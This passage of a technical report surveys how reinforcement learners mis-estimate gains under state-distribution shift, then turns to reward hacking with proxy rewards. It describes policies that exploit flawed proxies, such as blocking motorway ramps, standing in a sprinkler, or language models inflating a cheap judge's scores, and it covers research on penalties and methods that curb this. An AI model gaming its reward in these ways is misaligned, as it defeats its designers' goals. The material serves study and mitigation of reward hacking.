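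*Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) handles gaps in coverage pessimistically. It treats any action that the old policy never takes as a move to an artificial state where the reward is zero forever. Since all rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1, this can only underestimate a policy's value, and an optimal policy keeps its true value if the old policy covers everything the optimal policy does. The safeguard wouldn't help in the one-parameter example. The old policy goes right in state 2 with probability 0.01, so the action counts as covered even when the batch lacks it.

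Their experiments come close to isolating the effect of the state weights. They compared their method with Off-PAC, which corrects the action probabilities but keeps the old state weights, and made the two implementations otherwise as similar as possible. Both methods learned from fixed sets of old data: 500 runs of a random policy for a task of balancing a pole on a cart, and 1,000 runs of a partly trained policy mixed with random actions for a simulator of HIV treatment. Averaged over ten runs, their method ended up better on both tasks. The two methods performed similarly at first, but the gap grew as the policies moved away from the old one, as the error formula predicts. In the HIV task, Off-PAC barely improved on the old policy.

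Liu, Agarwal and colleagues also constructed a small task in which two states share a parameter. Off-PAC's gradient in this task is zero for every policy, even with perfect action values for the *new* policy, while the true gradient is positive everywhere. Here the action values are right and the state visits are wrong, the reverse of the mistake at $p = 0.0355$.

Later estimators relax some of the requirements. *DualDICE* (2019) doesn't need to know the old policy's action probabilities. *GenDICE* (2020) also works without discounting. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) first estimates how the starting distribution and the distribution after one step differ from the data, then builds up the full ratio by repeated updates. Implementations can clip extreme ratios for stability, which would reduce the weight of states that the old policy rarely visited.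 None of these methods removes the need for coverage, and *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) still assumes that the old data give some probability to every region the new policy visits.

For language models, learned occupancy ratios help little unless they treat similar prefixes as the same state. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix, so there are no other paths to average over, and the occupancy ratio is still the product of per-token probability ratios, which can become very large.

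### Looking a few steps ahead

A compromise is to include only the most recent ratios. Tomczak and colleagues multiply the current ratio by the square roots of the two before it. This keeps the variance bounded however long the run is, but ignores changes at earlier steps. Compared with PPO, the method improved performance on five of eight simulated robot tasks, by nearly half on the humanoid, and made no significant difference on the other three.

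In *Reflective Policy Optimization*, Gan, Yan and colleagues (2024) expand the true gain into a series whose first term is the surrogate. The second term accounts for pairs of changed decisions, the third for triples, and so on. The one-parameter example has only two decisions, so the second term, $-11(p-0.01)^2$, is the whole error. In longer tasks, each additional term multiplies the bound on the remaining error by $2\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, where $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance in any state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this shrinks the bound only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.5%. The TRPO bound guarantees nothing above the same limit.

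The second term contains the factor $r - 1$, which can be negative. A negative factor can make a bad later action more likely in a single sample, even though the average over many samples is correct. Gan and colleagues therefore replace $r - 1$ with $r$. Their method no longer follows the exact series, and the penalty in their guarantee includes a part proportional to the policy change rather than to its square.

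It had the best average return on all six robot tasks tested, for example 4,025 against PPO's 3,643 for a two-legged walker. A method using the original series did very badly, with a return of −137 on half cheetah, where PPO reached 2,408. Tomczak and colleagues' method scored below PPO on all six tasks. On the humanoid, where it had done best in their own experiments, it scored 2,736 against PPO's 5,608. The results of partial corrections evidently depend a lot on the implementation.

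### Penalising the shift itself

Instead of correcting for the new visits, a learner can avoid changing them much. The error formula implies

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{surrogate gain} - g_{\max} \sum_s \big| d_{\text{new}}(s) - d_{\text{old}}(s) \big|.$$

Achiam's bound replaces the sum with an upper limit based on changes in action probabilities. Touati, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization*, argue for limiting the shift in visited states directly, because many small changes in actions can add up to a large shift. Their method, PPO-DICE, subtracts a penalty for this shift from PPO's clipped objective.

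The difficulty is to measure the shift without running the new policy. PPO-DICE uses the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions of state–action pairs. A standard formula expresses this divergence with a scoring function $f$, much like a classifier that tells new visits from old ones:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \max_f \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f(s,a)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[e^{f(s,a)}\big] \Big\}.$$

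Touati and colleagues avoid needing new data for the first average by using a change of variable from *DualDICE*. They treat $f$ as a reward with an action-value function $h(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s',a')]$, where the new policy chooses $a'$. The discounted total of $f$ under the new policy then depends only on $h$ and the starting states, so the first average becomes $(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $h$ at the start. In the second average, $h(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s',a')]$ replaces $f$. The learner can estimate both averages from old transitions by sampling actions from the new policy.

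The method represents $h$ with a neural network and trains it alongside the policy. At the maximum, $f$ equals the logarithm of the occupancy ratio, up to a constant, so the method needs the same coverage as the learned weights do.

Touati and colleagues compared PPO-DICE with PPO on 19 Atari games, with ten runs each. PPO-DICE had the higher average score in 13 games. It scored 6,200 against PPO's 4,300 on Asterix, but 19,000 against 29,000 on BattleZone, and some of the smaller differences were within the noise. PPO-DICE also did better on most of the simulated robot tasks. The penalty can therefore help, but these scores don't measure how much it reduced the surrogate's error.

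The method also needs careful tuning. On a hopping robot, it worked well only with penalty weights between about 0.01 and 1. With too few updates, $h$ lagged behind the changing policy, and with too many, it overfit the batch. Without PPO's clip, the policy learned faster at first, but then its performance collapsed, so the penalty didn't replace the clip's limit on changes in action probabilities.

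In theory the penalty's weight should be at least $g_{\max}$, but Touati and colleagues use the 90th percentile of the advantages in the batch. In a typical batch from the one-parameter example, nearly all the advantages have an absolute value of about 0.005, so the weight would be about 0.005 instead of 10.89. With a weight that small, the penalty would hardly restrain the learner even if it measured the shift exactly.

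A weight of $g_{\max}$ can be far too strict, because it penalizes all shifts equally. In the corridor with the side exit, the visits change by 36.7 in total and $g_{\max}$ is 10.78, so the penalty is about 396, while the surrogate's actual error is about 7. Most of the change is lost visits to corridor states, where $g$ is close to zero.

*Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift* (2019) proposes a similar KL penalty instead of reweighting, because estimated ratios can make the gradients very noisy. For language models, the prefix budgets described earlier limit drift in a similar way but don't need a learned scoring function.

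### Starting episodes in other states

Reweighting can't replace missing data, but a learner can collect that data if it can choose where episodes begin. Kakade and Langford proposed starting episodes in states drawn from a chosen *restart distribution* $\mu$. If $\mu$ is fairly uniform, rarely visited states get both more samples and more weight in the surrogate.

If half of the 1,000 training episodes in the one-parameter example start in state 2, the chance that a batch collected with the old policy contains at least one −10 rises from about 10% to over 99%.

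The new starting states also change the learner's objective. With half the episodes starting in state 2, going right there lowers the average return so much that the new objective is highest at $p = 0$. From the real starting state, that policy returns 0.5, less than the old policy's 0.5039. Kakade and Langford warn of this problem for restricted classes of policies, and a policy with a single parameter is an extreme case. If the policy had a separate probability for each state, one policy would be best from both. A learner with shared parameters could use the restarts only to estimate the advantages in state 2 and keep the original state weights in its objective.

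Broader starts also allow a guarantee about the final policy. Let $d^*$ be the occupancy of an optimal policy from the real start, and $d_\mu$ the old policy's occupancy when training episodes start from $\mu$. The *distribution mismatch coefficient* is the largest ratio of target to training occupancy:

$$C = \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{d_\mu(s)}.$$

By the performance difference lemma, the old policy's shortfall is a sum of advantages over the optimal policy's visits. Replacing each advantage with the largest in its state can only increase the sum, and replacing $d^*$ with $C\,d_\mu$ can only increase it further:

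$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\le\; \sum_s d^*(s)\,\max_a A_{\text{old}}(s,a) \;\le\; C \sum_s d_\mu(s)\,\max_a A_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

The last sum is the largest surrogate gain still available in training. If it is 0.01 and $C$ is 10, the policy is within 0.1 of the optimum, but if $C$ is a billion, the same gain guarantees nothing useful. When training restarts from $n$ equally likely states, $C$ is at most $n/(1-\gamma)$, or 5,000 for Kakade and Langford's 50-state chain with $\gamma = 0.99$. Without restarts, $C$ is extremely large for this chain because the random policy almost never reaches the goal. The guarantee assumes that the learner can choose the best action in each state separately, so it is weaker when states share parameters.

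Similar coefficients appear in results on the speed of learning. In *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, Xiao (2022) divides the optimal policy's share of visits to each state by that state's starting probability, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. For a family of methods with growing step sizes, his bound on the number of updates is proportional to this coefficient. When the learner has to estimate action values from simulated runs, the bound on the number of samples grows with the cube of the coefficient, so a tenfold increase in the coefficient multiplies the bound by 1,000. With exact action values, some of the same methods have another guarantee that doesn't contain the coefficient, though its bound on the number of updates grows faster as the required accuracy increases.

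Outside simulators, resets are often impossible. Nobody can return a patient to an earlier stage of an illness to try another drug, or repeatedly place a physical robot in the middle of a fall. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that their reset assumption is much stronger than learning from a single, irreversible run. Resets are easier with text because a model can continue from any stored prefix, as Chen and colleagues did to compare several replies at the same point in a conversation. But if the model has used outside tools, the files and accounts it changed must also be restored. The learner also has to know which states to start from, and choosing uniformly among all possible texts would produce mostly gibberish.

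*Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) combines restarts with occupancy ratios and needs no physical reset. It starts imaginary runs from states in a fixed dataset, paired with actions from a known reference policy. The runs therefore give some weight to everything the reference distribution covers, but the method can't supply the outcome of an action missing from the data.

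### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect on the error | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps with fresh data | Keeps both factors small and measures the new visits | Many new runs | Rare losses can stay unseen, and finding them means suffering them |
| Full trajectory ratios | Replace the old visits with the new ones | Some old probability for every new action | Variance can grow exponentially with length |
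| Learned occupancy ratios | Replace the old visits with the new ones, using one weight per state | Old samples from every state the new policy reaches | Can't recover missing states or actions, and save little for text |
| Ratios over a few steps | Remove part of the error | Short stretches of old runs | Ignore more distant changes, with mixed results so far |
| Occupancy penalty | Limits the change in visits | An estimate of the shift and a suitable penalty weight | Treats harmless and harmful shifts alike |
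| Broader starting states | Give rare states more samples and more weight | Resets, and knowledge of where to start | Can favour a policy that does worse from the real start |

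## What carries over to imperfect rewards

In the worked examples, the reward was correct, and the surrogate misled the learner by giving the states the wrong weights. Real rewards are often *proxies*, stand-ins for what the designer wants, and a proxy can mislead the learner even if every state has the right weight. For example, a traffic controller might be rewarded for average speed when the goal is short journey times, and a language model might be rewarded according to another model's prediction of what people prefer.

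### Wrong weights and wrong rewards

In the one-parameter example, going right twice gives −10. Suppose the designer overlooked that outcome, and the proxy gives 1 for it instead. The old policy, with $p = 0.01$, goes right twice in one episode out of 10,000, so the proxy is correct in nearly all of its episodes. The expected proxy return is $0.5 + 0.5p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. Moving to $p = 1$ raises the expected proxy return by 0.495 but changes the expected true return by −10.50.

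If the reward were correct, a single episode of the new policy would return −10 and show that the surrogate was wrong. With the proxy, every new episode returns 1, so new data match the wrong prediction until somebody checks the real outcome.

Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, $R$ the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy. Even with the correct new visits,

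$$\text{proxy gain} - \text{true gain} = \sum_{s,a} \big(x_{\text{new}}(s,a) - x_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big)\big(\tilde R(s,a) - R(s,a)\big).$$

The surrogate's error is also a change in how often states are visited, multiplied by a second factor, $g(s)$. In both cases the second factor can be huge in a state the old policy rarely visits and barely affect an average over the old policy's behaviour, and optimisation can then make that state common.

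For small steps, the surrogate's error is second order because $g(s)$ shrinks with the step, but the proxy's error is generally first order because its mistake, $\tilde R - R$, doesn't depend on the policy. The proxy return has a slope of 0.5 at both $p = 0.01$ and $p = 0.03$. The true return has a slope of 0.28 at $p = 0.01$, so a small step still helps, but at $p = 0.03$ its slope is −0.16, so even the smallest step in the proxy's direction lowers the true return.

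Missing data can have the same effect as a wrong reward. A typical batch of 1,000 episodes contains no −10, and the surrogate estimated from it also predicts a gain of 0.495. A later batch may contain the −10 and correct the estimate, but the proxy never includes it.

### Defining reward hacking by correlation

*Reward hacking* usually means that a policy scores well on the proxy and badly on the true objective. It is hard to define precisely because a definition should exclude rewards that were never sensible proxies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) solves this by defining reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, which corresponds to the old policy in this report. The base policy might be typical human driving, or a language model before reinforcement learning.

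They scale visits to add up to one, so let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of a policy's visits that go to state $s$ and action $a$, and let $J$ be the average reward under those shares. A proxy is *$\rho$-correlated* if, over the base policy's states and actions, it has a correlation of $\rho > 0$ with the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did:

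$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

In a traffic simulator, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. Under ordinary driving, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher, so speed is a correlated proxy for journey time. A policy trained on speed alone makes the automated cars block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so such cases barely affected the correlation under ordinary driving.

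A correlation with the true reward places no limit on the proxy's error where the base policy never goes, and only a weak limit where it rarely goes. If a state–action pair accounts for one in 10,000 of the base policy's visits, the proxy can be wrong there by about 44 standard deviations and still have a correlation of 0.9.

Correlation gives extreme outcomes more weight than a plain count of mistakes would. In the one-parameter example, the proxy is right in 99.99% of episodes, but its correlation with the true return is only 0.33 because the −10 is so far from the other values. But in a typical batch, the proxy and the true return match in every episode, so the measured correlation is 1.

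### The improvement theorem

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain under two conditions. The proxy must be $\rho$-correlated under the base policy, and the new policy must never take an action in a state where the base policy had no chance of taking it. Write $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and

$$G = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{new}}, \tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}$$

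for the proxy gain in standard deviations. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{new}}, R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_{\text{new}}(s,a) - \mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}.$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two occupancies.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and subtracting $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new occupancy can raise the remainder's mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond this must come from an increase in the true reward.

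The theorem applies to the one-parameter example if each complete episode is treated as a single action. With the correct correlation of 0.33, it guarantees a gain of at least 0.0014 at $p = 0.02$, where the actual gain is 0.0017. At $p = 1$ it guarantees only that the loss is no more than about 29. The bound is highest near $p = 0.024$, so a learner that maximizes it would stop there, with a true gain of 0.0018, almost the best available. But the correlation measured in a typical batch is 1, which makes the penalty zero and the formula's lower bound at $p = 1$ the full 0.495.

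The right-hand side is zero for the base policy, so a learner that maximises it exactly can't end up worse than it started, but it may not improve either. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any correlation below 1, there is a task where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, yet the right-hand side is never positive.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by finding the worst true reward that the correlation allows. The gain, again in standard deviations, is then at least

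$$\rho\, G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

In the one-parameter example this gives exactly the true changes, 0.0017 at $p = 0.02$ and −10.50 at $p = 1$. An episode has only three possible outcomes, and the worst reward consistent with the correlation is the true reward. In states that the base policy never visits, the worst reward has no lower limit.

### Why occupancies, and why chi-squared

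Training from human preferences normally uses a different penalty, the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a similar guarantee in general, no matter which standard divergence it uses or how steeply it rises.

Their counterexample works like the corridor with the side exit. In one state the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1, and in the next state the values are reversed. Adding two other states where the rewards agree can bring the overall correlation to 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the base policy moves from the first state to the second with probability 1% per step, and the new policy with probability 2%. The KL divergence in the first state is only 0.004, but a third of that state's visits move to the second. The average true reward falls by 0.083, and the average proxy reward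 rises by the same amount. The action penalty is about 0.0003, so its weight would have to exceed 250 to cancel the proxy's gain. The theorem's penalty is 0.145, which is more than enough to cancel it. For any fixed weight, the action penalty fails on some task with $\gamma$ close enough to 1.

The choice of chi-squared over KL matters most for rare events. Both can be written as averages over the new policy's visits. Chi-squared averages the occupancy ratio minus 1, while KL averages the ratio's logarithm. In the corridor, the unsafe action goes from about one in a million of all choices to about one in a hundred, which adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence between the occupancies but 96 to the chi-squared divergence.

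When a language model answers a single prompt, the whole response counts as one action and the prompts come from a fixed list, so the divergence between action distributions equals the divergence between occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ once training covers multi-turn conversations or tool use.

### Results in five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic simulator and four other tasks. In the pandemic task, a policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. In the glucose task, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy gives the cost of insulin more weight than health. In the language model task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one serves as the true reward. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes all of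 them look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
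| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, state–action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, state–action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, all five policies ended up far below the base policy. The glucose task is the clearest example of why occupancy matters. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it moves patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising actions gave no improvement in this task, while penalising occupancies closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the occupancy penalty closed only 11% of the gap, because it kept the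 policy from falling far below the base policy but also prevented most of the possible improvement.

Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that choosing the best penalty weight requires the true reward, so these results are somewhat optimistic. They also found that the occupancy-penalised policies still visited some state–action pairs that the base policy never visited. The neural network that estimates the occupancy ratio had been trained too little, and training it more greatly reduced these visits. The network detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but it may have missed rare ones. Liu and colleagues leave the reliable handling of rare states as an open problem.

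### When the better policy is also unfamiliar

A penalty on unfamiliar behaviour discourages all new behaviour, good or bad. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested how often this is a problem. In each of four gridworlds, they trained a safe policy that stopped learning early, a hacking policy that learned from the proxy, and a better policy that learned from the true reward. They then checked whether any penalty weight would rank the better policy above both others.

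Suppose the safe, better and hacking policies have proxy returns of 10, 14 and 30, and the better and hacking policies are 2 and 4 away from the safe one. The better policy beats the safe one only if the weight is below $(14-10)/2 = 2$. It beats the hacking policy only if the weight is above $(30-14)/(4-2) = 8$, so it can't beat both at any weight. If the better policy earns less proxy reward than the hacking policy and is at least as far from the safe one, it can't beat the hacking policy at any positive weight.

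The table shows the percentage of ten runs in which a suitable weight existed. "Soft" policies are more likely to choose actions with higher estimated values, and "greedy" policies choose the action with the highest estimated value, except for the 5% of choices they make at random.

| Policy and penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
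| Soft, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the 16 combinations, no run had a suitable weight. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the learner won't do worse than the base policy. The test compares just three policies, and a learner with a penalty might find a fourth that is better than the safe one and closer to the safe one than the best one is. Something like this may have happened in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato gridworld, where the penalty raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17.

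Opryshko and colleagues instead have the agent judge each new experience by its likely effect on the policy. Before learning from a surprising reward, the agent simulates two short training runs, one with the experience and one without. It scores both resulting policies using its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In Box Moving, the agent is meant to push a box upwards, but one button gives a false reward of 5. The hacking strategy is to move the box down to keep pressing that button. Because the agent had first practised without the button, its estimates were higher for moving the box up, and it rejected the experiences with the false reward.

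The method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks. It needs initial data free of reward hacking, and on the robot tasks it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training. Its guarantee also requires the agent's estimates to be accurate for the two simulated policies, which may visit states that the initial data barely covered. The agent accepts a bad behaviour if its estimates already favour it.

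### Evidence from language-model training

A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses that the language model produced before reinforcement learning. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited data of this kind generally gives the best reward model only for the first update. After that, the policy produces different responses, and another reward model would fit them better. They assume that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so it has to trade accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others. The same difficulty arises when common and rare states share parameters.

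Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a stronger reward model as the standard of truth and found that the proxy's accuracy in comparing a summarising model's responses fell towards 50%, the level of chance, as the model moved away from its starting point. More and more advantages had the wrong sign, so updates made bad summaries more likely. The proxy reward kept rising while the true score collapsed. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of chatbot instructions, ordinary training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers from 37.8% to 26.9%. This is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition because the model ended up worse than it started.

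Ono and colleagues reduce or reverse the weight of responses whose advantage would flip sign if the reward model changed slightly. This raised the win rate to 48.6%. But when they made the usual KL penalty very weak, the true score collapsed under their method too.

Fresh responses alone don't solve the problem if the judge stays the same. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with a cheap judge model scoring each new response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company scored the model on separate test questions. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Scoring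 each response on a random half of the criteria reduced that fall to about 16 points. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias wouldn't make its score fall while the cheap judge's score rises.

New labels on the new policy's responses help more directly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences, refitting the reward model and training the policy. The gap between proxy and true scores narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some of the gap remained. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable, because policies that had exploited a bad reward model often failed to recover even with a better one.

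Ackermann and colleagues tried to get the same benefit without new labels by refitting the reward model on old responses, reweighted towards the current policy. The win rate of a 1-billion-parameter summarising model rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. The reweighting probably explains only part of this gain, because they limited noise by raising the probability ratios to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. In a separate comparison with one run per method, keeping the original reward model but measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%.

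A proxy doesn't necessarily fail as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward is a judge model's estimated probability that an answer is correct. While a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on this reward for 100 steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the model's true accuracy, even though the judge had not been calibrated on this model's answers. The run was short, though, and in Yang and colleagues' medical experiment the decline began only after about 240 steps.

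### How far the lesson extends

If the advantages are accurate, a positive gain predicted from old data justifies taking a small step and then measuring again. If the reward is a proxy, the new measurements have to include the true outcome, since more proxy scores would repeat the proxy's errors. Even a small step that raises the proxy score can make the true outcome worse.

Neither kind of check gives much information about rare states. If 1,000 randomly chosen episodes of the old policy contain no failure, the policy's failure rate could still be about 0.3%. A new policy that reaches the dangerous state 100 times as often might fail in 30% of episodes.

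The warning about state weights doesn't apply when the new policy has an expected advantage of zero or more at every state. For proxies, the corresponding condition is a limit on the proxy's error in every state. If the proxy is never wrong by more than 0.01, a policy that gains 0.05 per step in proxy reward gains at least 0.03 in true reward, whichever states it visits. Laidlaw and colleagues considered and rejected a definition of this kind because in many realistic cases the proxy's error is arbitrarily large in some states.
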